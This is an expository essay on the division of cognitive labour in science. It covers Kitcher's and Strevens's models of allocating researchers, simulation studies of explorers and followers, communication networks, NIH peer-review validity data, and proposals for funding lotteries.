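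King believes these cases count against any fixed ranking of virtues, because physicists gave testability and novelty more weight when their experimental prospects changed. Duerr and Fischer can accept this, since they let evaluators adjust their rankings and they include ease of testing among the signs of promise. However, a ranking that evaluators may adjust whenever circumstances change gives them little guidance in advance.

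Using ease of testing as a criterion also carries a risk, because physicists who examine only what their present equipment can detect may miss everything else. King therefore wants some physicists to test ugly models and others to make precise measurements or develop elegant theories that nobody can test yet, but does not say how many should do each.

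## Dividing researchers among rival programmes

Ranking programmes one by one cannot show how many people should work on each, because what another researcher adds depends on how many are already working on that programme. Even if everyone agrees which programme is most promising, the community may do better to keep some people on a rival.

Kitcher (1990) introduces the problem in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* with an imaginary day in the history of chemistry. Chemists in the 1780s had to choose between the phlogiston theory, on which burning materials give off a substance called phlogiston, and Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry, on which they combine with oxygen. In his example, the evidence favoured phlogiston by 0.51 to 0.49 on the morning of 23 April 1787, and an experiment at noon reversed the figures. If every chemist worked on the better-supported theory, they would all switch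 as soon as the news arrived. Anyone in charge of the chemists would have wanted some of them working on each theory, both before and after noon.

Laudan's distinction seems to remove the difficulty, since all the chemists could believe Lavoisier while a few went on working with phlogiston. Kitcher replies that a chemist who only wanted true beliefs would have no reason to pursue the theory that was probably false. His claim does not hold in general, because a less probable theory may offer a larger gain. It does hold when both programmes try to answer the same question and an answer is worth the same whichever programme produces it. In that case, the only good reason to join the less likely programme is that enough people are already working on the other.

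### Return functions

Kitcher describes each programme by a return function, which gives the probability that the programme succeeds if *n* researchers work on it. The function is zero when nobody does the work, rises as people join, and levels off at a limit *p*, which is the programme's chance of success with unlimited effort. One simple function of this kind is

*p*(*n*) = *p* × (1 − exp(−*kn*)),

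where *k* measures how quickly the programme responds to effort. On this function, each new researcher adds less than the one before.

*A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2014) illustrates Kitcher's argument with two incompatible approaches to the structure of DNA, one with a 0.7 chance of success and the other with 0.3. If everyone takes the more promising approach, the risk of never finding the structure is above 30 per cent, because researchers may fail even if their approach is right. Suppose that *k* is 0.1 for both approaches and that the field has 20 researchers. The first person to join the more promising approach raises its chance of success by 0.067. The twentieth raises it by only 0.010, but would add 0.029 by starting work on the other approach instead.

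To find the best split, let *n* researchers work on the favourite and 20 − *n* on the underdog. Only one approach can be right, so we can add their chances of success:

*S*(*n*) = 0.7 × (1 − exp(−0.1*n*)) + 0.3 × (1 − exp(−0.1(20 − *n*))).

The total is highest when a little more effort would add the same amount on either side:

0.07 × exp(−0.1*n*) = 0.03 × exp(−0.1(20 − *n*)).

Taking logarithms gives 0.1 × (2*n* − 20) = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85, so *n* is about 14.2. Rounded to whole people, 14 should work on the favourite and 6 on the underdog.

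| On the favourite | On the underdog | Chance that the field succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0.605 |
| 17 | 3 | 0.650 |
| 14 | 6 | 0.663 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.632 |
| 8 | 12 | 0.595 |

Dividing the field brings a modest gain of about 6 percentage points, and a split doesn't have to be optimal to achieve most of it. Any split that puts between 9 and 19 of the 20 researchers on the favourite is better than putting all 20 on it.

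### Why small fields should concentrate

The same equation works for a field of any size *N*. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the limits for the favourite and the underdog, the favourite's best lead over the underdog is

*n* − (*N* − *n*) = ln(*p*₁/*p*₂) / *k*,

which is about 8.5 researchers in the example. The lead does not depend on the size of the field. With 100 researchers, the best split is therefore about 54 to 46, which is nearly even although one approach is more than twice as likely to be right. With fewer than about 8.5 researchers, the favourite cannot reach its full lead even if everyone joins it, so everyone should. Since people come in whole numbers, the tenth researcher is the first who should work on the underdog.

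Small fields should therefore concentrate on their best approach, unless the rivals have similar chances of success or respond quickly to effort. If the chances were 0.55 and 0.45, the lead would shrink to 2 researchers. If *k* were 0.5 instead of 0.1, so that a few people could achieve most of what an approach allows, the lead would be 1.7 even with chances of 0.7 and 0.3.

Work on long shots can also be worthwhile in a large field. In the 20-person field, one researcher should work on the underdog as long as its chance of being right is above about 0.105. In a field of 50, a chance of just over 0.005 would be enough, because the fiftieth person on the favourite adds almost nothing. These thresholds make Fleisher's point about neglect precise by showing how much a theory's neglect can make up for its improbability. But a large field usually has many long shots and only a few people to divide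 among them.

The rule about small fields applies to the size of the whole field, not to the number of researchers one funder supports. If 18 researchers already work on the favourite, a funder who can pay for only two more should put both on the underdog.

The advice also changes if a programme needs a critical mass. Kitcher considers a second return function, which rises slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off. A lone researcher on the underdog may then achieve almost nothing, while a team of five might achieve almost everything the approach can. A field with enough people to staff both programmes fully should do so, but if it has too few to staff even one, Kitcher shows that they should all join the favourite.

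Theories raise a further complication, because people may go on developing a false theory without finding out that it is false. In Kitcher's model of this case, working on both theories can settle which is true, but leaves the true one less developed than if everyone had worked on it from the start. Let *q*₁ and *q*₂ be the probabilities of the two theories, which add up to 1, and let *p* be the chance that a true theory overcomes its present difficulties if enough people work on it. If everyone works on one theory, the community gains *u*₁ if it is true and loses *u*₁ if it is false. If the community divides and settles the question, it gains *u*₂. Division is then better if

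*p* × *u*₂ > (*q*₁ − *q*₂) × *u*₁.

If *p* is 0.8 and settling the question is worth half of *u*₁, the community should divide whenever the theories' probabilities differ by less than 0.4. The chemists of 1787, with a difference of 0.02, would be well within that limit.

### What truth-seekers would choose

In another of Kitcher's stories, chemists want to know the structure of an important molecule. Everybody agrees that a chemist is more likely to find it with X-ray photographs than by guessing and building models, so every chemist uses X-rays. They never find the structure, because only model-building would have worked.

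Knowing what their colleagues are doing doesn't help the chemists if each only wants to be on the side that finds the answer. A newcomer to the 20-person field would compare the favourite's chance of success with the underdog's after joining. The favourite's is higher whenever it has at least as many people, and each person who joins raises it further. The newcomer would choose differently by asking how much each choice adds to the chance that *somebody* finds the answer. Kitcher regards this as an altruistic standard and doubts that philosophers have usually meant this by rationality. The two standards correspond to what is worth pursuing for an individual and for the community.

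Kitcher allows that staying with a losing theory can be unreasonable. He thinks that Joseph Priestley probably held on to phlogiston for too long, but that it did chemistry no harm to have a few people give the theory every chance. He says much the same of Alexander du Toit, one of the few geologists who kept developing continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s.

### Credit in place of a planner

Nobody assigns most scientists to programmes, so Kitcher asks whether ambition could divide them among rival approaches. He assumes that the discoverer wins a prize, and that everyone on the successful approach has an equal chance of being the discoverer. An approach then becomes less attractive as it gets more crowded, because more people share its chance of success. If extra effort quickly raises each approach's chance of success, self-interested scientists will divide so that the more promising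 approach gets about *p*₁/(*p*₁ + *p*₂) of the field, or 14 people out of 20.

The match with the best split in the DNA example is a coincidence, because Kitcher's result requires a large *k* and *k* there is only 0.1. An equal-share prize would leave all 20 people on the favourite, where each has a 0.605/20 ≈ 0.030 chance of the prize and the first to leave would have a chance of only 0.029. With slower programmes, ambition can fail to divide researchers, just as the love of truth does.

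Critical mass makes it even harder for anyone to leave the favoured approach. Suppose five people are enough to give an approach its full chance of success, but on Kitcher's second function one person gives it only about 10 per cent of that chance and two people about 35 per cent. If all 20 researchers work on the favourite, each has a 0.035 chance of winning the prize. A researcher who moved to the rival alone would have a chance of about 0.031, so nobody moves. If two moved together, each would have a chance of about 0.053, and others would then follow until 14 worked on the favourite and 6 on the rival. Kitcher concludes that it can be useful for laboratory directors to have the power to move a whole group at once.

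Michael Strevens studied other ways of giving credit in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). Under the scheme he calls Marge, scientists earn credit in proportion to how much they raise their programme's chance of success. This would produce the best split in the DNA example. If the researchers chose one after another, the first nine would join the favourite. The tenth would raise the favourite's chance of success by 0.027 but the underdog's by 0.029, and so would join the underdog. After twenty choices, 14 researchers would be working on the favourite and 6 on the underdog.

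Science uses the priority rule, which gives the credit to whoever makes a discovery first and little or nothing to anyone who arrives later. Although this looks unfair to a team that finishes a week behind, Strevens argues that the rule allocates researchers so that society benefits as much as possible. His argument applies when both programmes could succeed and a second success would add little. If the favourite has a 60 per cent chance of success, then a success by the underdog has a 60 per cent chance of being redundant. Under Marge, which doesn't account for this, too many researchers join the underdog. Under the priority rule, fewer join it because they know they may lose the race.

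These models have antecedents in economics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* places them in a tradition that looks for an invisible hand in science, by which people who pursue their own advantage serve the common goal. But credit can also give scientists bad incentives. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, objects that Strevens's defence assumes that published findings would replicate. The priority rule gives scientists little reason to check, since the second team gets no credit. The argument also doesn't require scientists to care only about credit. Using an economic model, Kevin Zollman found in 2018 that science often does best with people who want both credit and truth.

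### How much do scientists know about one another?

In Strevens's and Kitcher's models, the scientists all know how many people work on each programme and what the programmes' true return functions are. In *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) tested what happens when scientists know less. They simulated 500 scientists choosing between an easier and a harder project under the Marge scheme. The projects offered the same reward and the same maximum chance of success, but the harder one needed more people to reach that maximum.

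The simulation placed the scientists at random on a grid of 35 by 35 units, where distance represented how easily two people communicate. When everybody could see everybody else, the simulation reproduced Strevens's results, and most scientists worked on the harder project. When they could see no further than 12 units, most moved to the easier one. When they could see less than 7 units, nobody worked on the harder project.

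This happened because each scientist saw only a few colleagues and took them to be the whole field. In the DNA example, a researcher who knew of only five colleagues would think everyone should join the favourite. If all 20 researchers were equally badly informed, they would all join it.

Scientists might estimate how many researchers work on each programme by treating the people they know as a sample. Muldoon and Weisberg doubt this would work, since researchers mostly talk to others with similar interests and seldom know how large their field is. That seems right for individuals, but a funder who sees applications from the whole field is better placed to count the researchers on each programme.

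Muldoon and Weisberg also let the scientists disagree about how easy the projects were, while keeping their average opinion correct. This did less harm. Even when the standard deviation of their estimates was 0.02, as large as the true value for one of the projects, about 7 per cent of the scientists ended up on the wrong project. The figure rose to nearly 12 per cent when the two projects differed more. In these simulations, at least, knowing what colleagues were working on mattered more than judging the projects accurately.

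Their other objection is that the probabilities make no sense as objective facts. Chemists could not have understood combustion through phlogiston however many of them tried, so the programme's real chance of success was zero. Researchers can still use the model to make decisions in advance, because the 0.7 and 0.3 in the example express what they can reasonably expect before they know which approach is right. But this means scientists may disagree about the figures, and no measurement will show who is correct.

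### Explorers and followers on a landscape

In Kitcher's model, scientists choose between two fixed programmes, but in most research people choose among many slightly different approaches and do not know in advance which are any good. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon 2009) represents such a field as a grid of 101 by 101 squares. Each square stands for an approach, a particular combination of question, method and background theory. The square's height stands for the significance of what a scientist would learn by using that approach. Most of the grid is flat, but there are two hills.

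In Weisberg and Muldoon's model, simulated scientists start on the flat ground and move one square at a time. Scientists called controls ignore everyone else and climb whenever they find a slope. Followers prefer squares that others have visited and found significant, while mavericks prefer squares that nobody has visited.

| Strategy | Runs in which 10 scientists found both peaks | Share of significant approaches that 400 scientists explored |
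|---|---|---|
| Controls | 95% | 24% in 500 rounds |
| Followers | 0% | 17% in 1,000 rounds |
| Mavericks | 99% | 90% in 200 rounds |

Ten mavericks also found both peaks much faster than ten controls, taking 80 rounds on average compared with about 6,000 in the runs where the controls succeeded. Followers tended to walk in circles around each other's tracks.

Weisberg and Muldoon then added 10 mavericks to 400 followers, which raised the share of significant approaches explored from 17 to 28 per cent. They concluded that mavericks stimulate followers to discover more, and that a mixture of the two is the best way to divide the work. The figures do not establish this, because 10 mavericks on their own explored 12 per cent in the same time, which would account for the whole increase.

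Thoma (2015), in *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited*, points out that in Weisberg and Muldoon's simulations, groups of mavericks alone did better than any mixture of mavericks and followers. Weisberg and Muldoon had anticipated this objection, arguing that mavericks are more expensive because they cannot borrow equipment and techniques from their neighbours. But their model does not include costs, and followers did so badly that they might not be worth including even if they were cheap. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor*, also argue that the simulations fail to show a benefit from dividing the work, and that seeking novelty is not always the best strategy.

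Thoma blames two features of the model. First, followers repeat work that others have done, although they gain nothing from repetition in the simulation. Second, scientists know only about the squares next to their own. This is like assuming that an economist in the 1930s could work on a topic close to John Maynard Keynes's without hearing that he had published the *General Theory*.

In Thoma's own model, explorers move as far as they can from what others have done, while extractors look for a new approach close to the best one anyone else has found. Neither type repeats earlier work on purpose. Thoma also varied how far scientists could see and move. When they could move only one square, groups of explorers made faster progress than mixed groups. After 50 rounds, 40 explorers had discovered 15 per cent of the total significance, compared with 8 per cent for a half-and-half group. When scientists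 could move three squares or more, mixed groups did best, and their advantage grew up to a range of ten squares, the longest limited range Thoma tried.

Mixed groups were also more reliable. At a range of ten squares, the results of all-extractor groups after 150 rounds had a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points across runs, compared with 3.1 points for groups with 40 per cent explorers. But progress slowed again when scientists could move anywhere on the grid, apparently because the extractors all rushed to the higher hill and neglected the lower one.

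In mixed groups at the ten-square range, extractors discovered more than four times as much per round as explorers. A scientist who wants to make many significant discoveries should therefore become an extractor, even though the community needs some explorers. Thoma suggests that fame and grants for novel work may offset this disadvantage of exploring. A funder who judged scientists only by their own results would probably drop the explorers, whose discoveries are valuable partly because extractors build on them.

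### When less communication helps

Diversity can also disappear because scientists learn from each other too quickly. Zollman studied this by simulating scientists who are trying to find out which of two hypotheses is true, such as whether acid or bacteria cause ulcers. They run experiments, share the results with the colleagues they are connected to, and revise their beliefs by the rules of probability. Weisberg (2010), in *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor*, reports that Zollman ran the simulation 10,000 times for each pattern of connections.

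Groups of ten scientists reached the truth more often when they sat in a ring, each sharing results only with two neighbours, than when everyone shared with everyone. But when fully connected groups succeeded, they were about five times as fast. They failed more often because everyone hears about an unlucky early experiment and may give up the better theory at once, so nobody produces the data that would correct the mistake. In a ring, somebody is usually still working on the theory when better results arrive. The 1954 study that seemed to rule out bacteria in the stomach may have discouraged ulcer researchers in this way.

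The ring preserves what Zollman calls transient diversity. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), he argues that a community should keep pursuing several theories long enough to avoid discarding a good one too early, but not so long that it never agrees. It can do this by limiting the information its members receive or by having them start with strong opinions. Doing both is worse than doing just one, because the disagreement then lasts too long.

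The advice to communicate less has not held up well. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) reran the simulations with other settings and found that sparse networks have an advantage only in a small range of cases, where learning is especially difficult because there are few scientists, experiments are small, and the theories perform almost equally well. Elsewhere, fully connected groups reach the truth about as often and do so sooner. A real community can seldom tell which case it is in, so restricting communication on the strength of the model would be risky. The broader claim that it helps to pursue several theories for a while is better supported, because it holds in many different models.

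However, *Theory-choice, transient diversity and the efficiency of scientific inquiry* (2019) simulated scientists exchanging arguments and found that diversity went together with success only under certain conditions. Pöyhönen (2017), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, extended the landscape model and found that diversity helps only if the problem is difficult enough, because people who look elsewhere waste their time when the best approach is easy to find.

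A more recent review, *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* (2024), covers formal models, case studies and experiments on groups of people. It argues that many apparently unrelated mechanisms help groups find better solutions for the same reason. Sparse networks, noisy communication and people's reluctance to change their minds all delay agreement while the group tries more options, so the group takes longer to reach a solution. The experiments make the principle more credible, but solving a puzzle in an afternoon is very different from developing a scientific theory over decades.

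### How far to trust the models

None of these models takes its numbers from a real field. Weisberg and Muldoon say that their landscape does not represent any particular science and that it would be premature to draw quantitative conclusions from it. Kitcher's *k* is a free parameter. Estimating it would require knowing how a programme's chance of success changed as people joined, but each programme runs only once. The figures of 14 and 6 are therefore illustrative and not a basis for staffing decisions.

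The models also leave out where new programmes come from. *A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor* points out that the people who create theories would otherwise be developing existing ones. A field that assigned everyone to existing programmes, even in ideal proportions, would therefore have nobody left to start new ones. In the paper's simulation, working on a theory becomes more rewarding as more colleagues join, because they can specialise, but less rewarding as contributions accumulate and the novelty wears off. Scientists gather around one theory, exhaust it, and then start new ones, in a repeating cycle.

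Kitcher's basic argument assumes only that returns on the favourite diminish and that a few people could advance the underdog, so it does not depend on the doubtful details. It also holds when estimates of the underdog's chances are fairly inaccurate. In the 20-person field, six people working on the underdog do more good there than they would on the favourite as long as the underdog's chance of being right is above about 0.17, even if everyone believed it was 0.3. But if the chance is really 0.1, all six should have joined the favourite. The community does not need precise probabilities, but someone still has to be able to tell an underdog with a reasonable chance from one with very little.

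## How well anyone can foresee which research will succeed

Keeping a few researchers on an unpopular programme helps only if somebody can tell a reasonable long shot from a hopeless one. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can, at least when the results are many years away. The dispute is partly conceptual, but there is also evidence from studies comparing reviewers' scores for proposals with what the funded projects later achieved.

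### The equivalence principle

The philosopher Jamie Shaw takes the most sceptical view of whether anyone can foresee which research will succeed. In a 2022 paper that Fischer discusses, he defends an "equivalence principle": "We can treat all research proposals as equally viable forerunners of success". If this is right, nobody can give good reasons for choosing one proposal over another, and the choice is a matter of taste.

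Shaw builds on Feyerabend, who thought it absurd to demand a guarantee that research will perform well before anyone has done the work that could supply one. Virmajoki (2023) takes the argument deeper in *Pursuitworthiness in the scheme of futures*. Reviewers must judge a proposal by their current theories, methods and standards, but the research may overturn any of these. Galileo's programme fitted badly with the physics of his day and then helped to replace it. The right standards for judging research would therefore be those that exist once it is over, so we could recognise worthwhile research only in retrospect.

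Virmajoki adds two older arguments that nobody can predict a discovery. First, to predict the invention of a radically new concept, we would have to describe the concept, and then we would already have invented it. Second, to predict a discovery from a theory, we need good grounds for trusting the theory, but sometimes the discovery itself would be the main grounds.

These arguments concern what researchers will find, but a reviewer can often judge whether a project will find something without knowing what. In Virmajoki's example, funders of fusion experiments cannot say whether fusion will ever be commercially useful, but they have good reason to expect to find out from the experiments. Feyerabend's argument also assumes that research will overturn much of what we now believe. If most current theories are sound, reviewers who rely on them will rarely be wrong.

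Not knowing two proposals' chances of success is also different from knowing that their chances are equal. A reviewer with no information may treat the two alike, but even weak evidence would be enough to break the tie. To establish the equivalence principle, Shaw therefore needs evidence that reviewers' judgements are unrelated to success. Even then, a funder choosing between two proposals that are equally likely to succeed should take the cheaper one, or the one that would teach us more.

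### Why Shaw exempts urgent science

Shaw thinks the principle holds for what he calls luxury science, which has no deadline, such as experimental tests of the faint radiation that Stephen Hawking predicted black holes would emit. He thinks it fails for urgent science, where a practical or moral need sets a timeline, as with a vaccine in a pandemic. Fischer points out that "luxury" here does not mean expensive or useless, since most theoretical physics would count as luxury science and costs comparatively little.

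Shaw (2022), in *Revisiting the Basic/Applied Science Distinction*, explains that deadlines should matter because, over several decades, too many things change at once for anybody to foresee where research will lead. He takes an example from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. Between 1900 and 1912, Planck, Einstein, Rutherford and Bohr built up the theory that engineers later used to make discharge lamps for lighting roads. A planner in 1900 could have foreseen this only by anticipating the theory, the lamp and the popularity of the motor car. Practical work can have equally surprising results. During the Second World War, technicians struggled to read noisy radar signals, and about twenty years later reflection on their problem led to detection theory, which became influential in psychology.

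Shaw contrasts these cases with a cost-effective battery for commercial planes. He thought it reasonable to call such a battery possible within five years, because large batteries were already well advanced, the materials were abundant, and strict safety rules made it unlikely that a rival technology would suddenly make the battery pointless. Twenty years earlier, the same forecast would have been speculation. Shaw conjectures that forecasts are generally more reliable over short periods, and his rough survey of the evidence suggested that scientists' ability to predict research falls sharply after about five years.

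He proposes three conditions for calling a project urgent:

- Feasibility. The people, equipment, money and legal permissions are available.
- The epistemic condition. Researchers can predictably obtain the knowledge in time.
- The moral condition. The need is serious enough, for instance because the knowledge would prevent suffering.

A project to build a bomb by next Saturday that harms only foreign spies would fail the epistemic condition, even if a president had set the deadline. Shaw's main case is research on people displaced by climate change. Scientists could fairly quickly model which countries are best able to take them in, because much of the data already exists. It is less clear that they could soon work out which countries' emissions caused a particular flood or drought. Whether research meets the moral condition can also vary from place to place. Research on these refugees may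 be urgent for a funder in Germany but not for one in Sri Lanka, which is unlikely to host many of them and has more pressing problems.

The epistemic condition weakens the contrast between urgent and luxury science. A project counts as urgent only if we can already foresee that it will deliver, so the success of urgent science is foreseeable almost by definition. The deadline itself doesn't make success easier to foresee. Fischer's better explanation is that research is more predictable when it answers a well-defined need. Researchers can then divide the work into steps and check each one, whereas in basic research an unexpected early result is more likely to change the whole project.

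Fischer also argues that basic research can have deadlines. Shaw holds that scientists have no purely epistemic reason to want a result sooner, and that basic researchers hurry for the sake of promotion and prestige. Fischer replies that a project that isn't expected to produce results for decades may stop attracting researchers, and then the results will never arrive. Particle physicists fear this will happen if no large collider follows the present one. This is a good reply to Shaw's claim about deadlines, but it shows only that funders of basic research have to choose, and sometimes soon. It doesn't show that they can choose well, and Fischer grants that the success of basic research is harder to predict.

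### Review scores and results at the NIH

Predictive validity studies test how well reviewers foresee success by comparing their scores with later results. The largest ones use data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which supports more than 300,000 scientists. According to *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, the NIH has allocated its grants largely by peer review since the end of the Second World War.

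For most of the period these studies cover, up to three reviewers read each application and gave it a first score. The committee rejected 40 to 50 per cent of applications without discussing them. It discussed and scored the rest, and the NIH converted the scores into percentiles, with 0 as the best. Its institutes then mostly funded applications in order of percentile until the money ran out.

Two early studies, one of more than 400 grant renewals and the other of 1,492 heart, lung and blood grants, found no correlation between reviewers' percentile scores and later productivity. A larger analysis, of 137,215 grants awarded between 1980 and 2008, then found a clear correlation. A score one standard deviation worse, or about 10 points, was associated with 15 per cent fewer citations, 7 per cent fewer publications and 14 per cent fewer patents. These figures compare applicants with similar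 publication records, careers and institutions whose proposals went to the same committee in the same year, so the reviewers were not simply rewarding famous applicants.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data but kept only the 102,740 grants with a percentile of 20 or better. Grants with worse scores would have little chance of funding today, so the useful question is whether reviewers can rank the good ones. Among these grants, percentiles accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation in citations. In random pairs of one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant had the better score only about 54 per cent of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect percentile of 0, 334 produced no citations.

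The two analyses are compatible. Among the grants that Fang and colleagues studied, each percentile point cost about 9.6 citations, and the standard deviation of the percentiles was about 5.6. A grant one standard deviation worse therefore received about

9.6 × 5.6 ≈ 54

fewer citations. But grants with similar scores differed from one another far more than that, with a standard deviation of about 605. The share of the variation that goes with the score is roughly

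(54 / 605)² ≈ 0.008,

or just under 1 per cent. Reviewers' scores contain real information, but a great deal of luck and unforeseen difficulty hides it in any single case.

Even so, 1 per cent of the variation can matter to a funder with thousands of grants. Suppose the NIH could afford only half of these 102,740. If it chose by score instead of at random, the average percentile of the grants it funded would be nearly 5 points better, which corresponds to somewhat less than 50 extra citations per grant. The average grant in the full dataset received 291 citations, so the gain is around 15 per cent. An applicant who just misses the cut can still fairly complain that the decision was close to random.

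This estimate probably overstates foresight, because other factors may explain part of the trend. Fang and colleagues note that citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, while newer grants tended to have better scores because competition had grown. Recent grants would then look better on both measures. That cannot explain the whole effect, since it also appeared among grants from the same year in the earlier analysis. Grants with poor scores also often received reduced budgets, which could have held back their results.

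Fang and colleagues conclude that reviewers can identify the very best applications, those with percentiles of 2 or better, but cannot usefully distinguish between those from 3 to 20. The first claim is well supported. The second relies partly on finding no significant difference between neighbouring percentiles, but a steady decline in productivity can be too small to detect between 9 and 10 and still separate 4 from 19. *Research Funding*, which presents the same reanalysis in arguing for a lottery, calls the differences in median productivity within this range trivial. That is true for predicting how one grant will turn out, but the differences matter more when a funder is choosing thousands of grants.

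The NIH results also fit badly with Shaw's five-year limit. The publication counts cover the five years after each grant was approved, while the citation counts run to 2013, more than thirty years for the oldest grants. Reviewers' scores predicted citations better than they predicted publications. Publications and citations are different kinds of success, so this isn't a clean test of how foresight changes with time, but it gives no sign that reviewers' foresight stops at five years.

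### What citations miss

Citations measure how much attention a piece of work gets from other researchers. Researchers may cite a paper because it is useful, because its authors are well known, or to correct its mistakes. A careful project that shows an idea doesn't work may save others years of effort and still get few citations.

Reviewers and citing authors also come from the same scientific community. If they share a taste for certain topics, the reviewers' scores will predict citations even if the taste is mistaken. A correlation between the two may therefore show only that reviewers can foresee what their colleagues will like, not what is true or important. Douglas (2026), in *A Science Funding System Beyond the Linear Model*, complains more broadly that publications, citations and further grants are meaningful to scientists but do not show whether the public became healthier or better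 off.

Rejected proposals are a bigger problem. These studies include only work that the NIH funded, so they cannot show whether the rejected projects would have done worse. Tracking the rejected projects would not settle the question either. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, cite an estimate that researchers abandon between a third and a half of the projects that funders turn down. The rest continue with less money or after a delay, so a poor result may be due to the rejection itself.

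### An experiment with 142 reviewers

If reviewers could tell how good a proposal was, they should agree with one another. Boudreau and colleagues note that earlier studies routinely found very low agreement, sometimes hardly better than chance. They then ran an experiment at an American medical school that was offering grants for research on a disease of the hormone system. Each of 142 researchers scored 15 randomly assigned proposals, out of 150, on a scale from 1 to 10, which produced 2,130 scores. The reviewers did not know who had written the proposals or who else was reviewing them.

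Differences between proposals accounted for 26 per cent of the variation in scores, and differences between reviewers, some of whom were simply harsher, for another 19 per cent. With both removed, scores still had a standard deviation of 1.7 points. We can use this figure to estimate how often a small panel would get a ranking wrong. Suppose one proposal deserves a full point more than another, and separate panels of three reviewers score them. The standard deviation of the difference between the two averages is

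1.7 × √(2/3) ≈ 1.4,

so, if reviewers' errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the worse proposal will come out ahead about 24 per cent of the time. With 14 reviewers each, the figure falls to about 6 per cent. These estimates already assume that the funder has corrected for harsh and lenient reviewers.

Adding reviewers cannot remove an error they all share, however, and the experiment found two patterns that might be such errors. In one, reviewers gave lower scores to proposals close to their own research. The reviewers whose past work was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than those whose work was most distant. Reviewers received proposals at random, so the distance itself must have caused the difference. Boudreau and colleagues think experts are harsher because they notice more flaws. They calculate that a ranking based only on the closest experts would have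 moved the average proposal by more than 30 places out of 150. A funder who brings in outsiders to broaden a panel may therefore change which proposals win.

Reviewers also penalised novelty. Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty by listing each proposal's subject keywords and counting the pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of medical papers. Other things being equal, the most novel proposals scored 2.7 points lower than the least novel. But a little novelty raised scores, and most of the penalty fell on the most novel fifth of proposals.

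This finding is much less secure than the one about expertise, because nobody can assign novelty to proposals at random. Boudreau and colleagues had to adjust for topic, the applicant's publications and features of the text, and they had the necessary data for only 689 scores. Each proposal had about 14 reviewers, so these scores come from only around 50 proposals, which is few for so many adjustments. Without adjustments, the penalty was only 0.25 points, which could easily be due to chance. Boudreau and colleagues also acknowledge that very novel proposals may really be worse on average. They did not track what became of the proposals, so the experiment cannot show whether the low scores were a mistake.

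The way funders combine scores may add to the problem. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, point out that agencies typically take a simple average, while novel ideas are less likely to get high marks from every reviewer. If five reviewers each give a safe proposal 7 out of 10 and give a bold one 10, 10, 9, 3 and 2, the safe proposal wins by 7 to 6.8, although three of the five thought the bold one was outstanding. If a great success is worth many modest ones, the funder may have chosen wrongly even though every reviewer gave an honest and reasonable score.

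### Choosing by lottery

If reviewers cannot rank good proposals reliably, a funder could use a partial or modified lottery, in which reviewers screen the proposals and the funder picks at random from those that pass. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers identify the best 20 per cent and that the funder then choose among these at random or according to its own priorities. By 2016 the Health Research Council of New Zealand was using a lottery for its Explorer Grants.

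Douglas proposes a much looser screen for curiosity-driven research. Reviewers would check only that the researcher and the project meet a minimum standard of competence, for example a doctorate and peer-reviewed publications in the field. Proposals that passed could stay in the draw for several rounds, so applicants would not have to keep rewriting them. Researchers would no longer need to promise implausible benefits. Douglas hopes this would save a great deal of work, and mentions a recent suggestion in *Nature* that researchers may now spend more competing for grants than the grants are worth.

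The version that Fang and colleagues suggest would save little more than the final ranking, because reviewers would still have to compare all the applications to find the best 20 per cent. On the rough estimate above, a funder who could afford only half of that group would give up as much as 15 per cent of the citations. Douglas's version would save far more effort, but it would also discard whatever reviewers know about the difference between an excellent application and a merely competent one. The value of that knowledge is uncertain, because hardly anyone has seen what the merely competent applications would achieve.

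A compromise would fit the NIH evidence better than either proposal. Suppose a funder has 100 applications and money for 10. It could fund the best 2 outright, reject the weakest 80, and choose 8 of the remaining 18 by lottery. The funder would then use the reviewers' judgement at the top, where the evidence for it is strongest, and tell the applicants in the lottery that luck decided.

Douglas expects a lottery to reduce the bias against unorthodox ideas, but it can help only proposals that reach the draw. In 1981 Barry Marshall was still training in internal medicine, and he might not have passed a screen that required a doctorate and publications on ulcers. Outstanding researchers who win funding under the present system could also lose it through bad luck, and Douglas suggests supporting some people directly instead of their projects. Agencies would have to stop claiming that they fund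 only the best science, which Douglas thinks would be more honest.

A lottery would help funders test how well reviewers' scores predict success, which is useful even to people who trust reviewers. If a funder draws at random from proposals with a wide range of scores, it can later compare the winners' results with their scores. It can also follow the losers to see what difference the money made. Douglas wants agencies to assess any lottery through continuing experiments, and these comparisons would be a good place to start.

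### Preparing for several futures

Virmajoki accepts that we often cannot predict which programme will succeed, but thinks we can still compare criteria for choosing programmes by describing several ways science might develop and asking how well each criterion would serve us in each.

Philosophical theories of science can supply the scenarios. If Kuhn was right, a period of steady work within a paradigm will eventually end in a crisis. Virmajoki applies this idea to CERN's planned Future Circular Collider. The collider might find new particles, or find nothing and bring on a crisis. Its failures might also rule out enough possibilities to prepare the way for a new theory. If nobody builds it, physicists might turn to precise measurements at low energies. Structural realists hold that the mathematical structure of successful theories survives when scientists replace them. If they are right,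 physicists should expect much more continuity.

Virmajoki concludes that in choosing a criterion we also choose which futures to be ready for. Favouring whatever extends the present programme works well if the future is continuous with the present, but in a crisis it leaves scientists with no alternative to develop. Continuing some work on rival programmes wastes a little effort if there is no crisis, but gives scientists an alternative if there is one.

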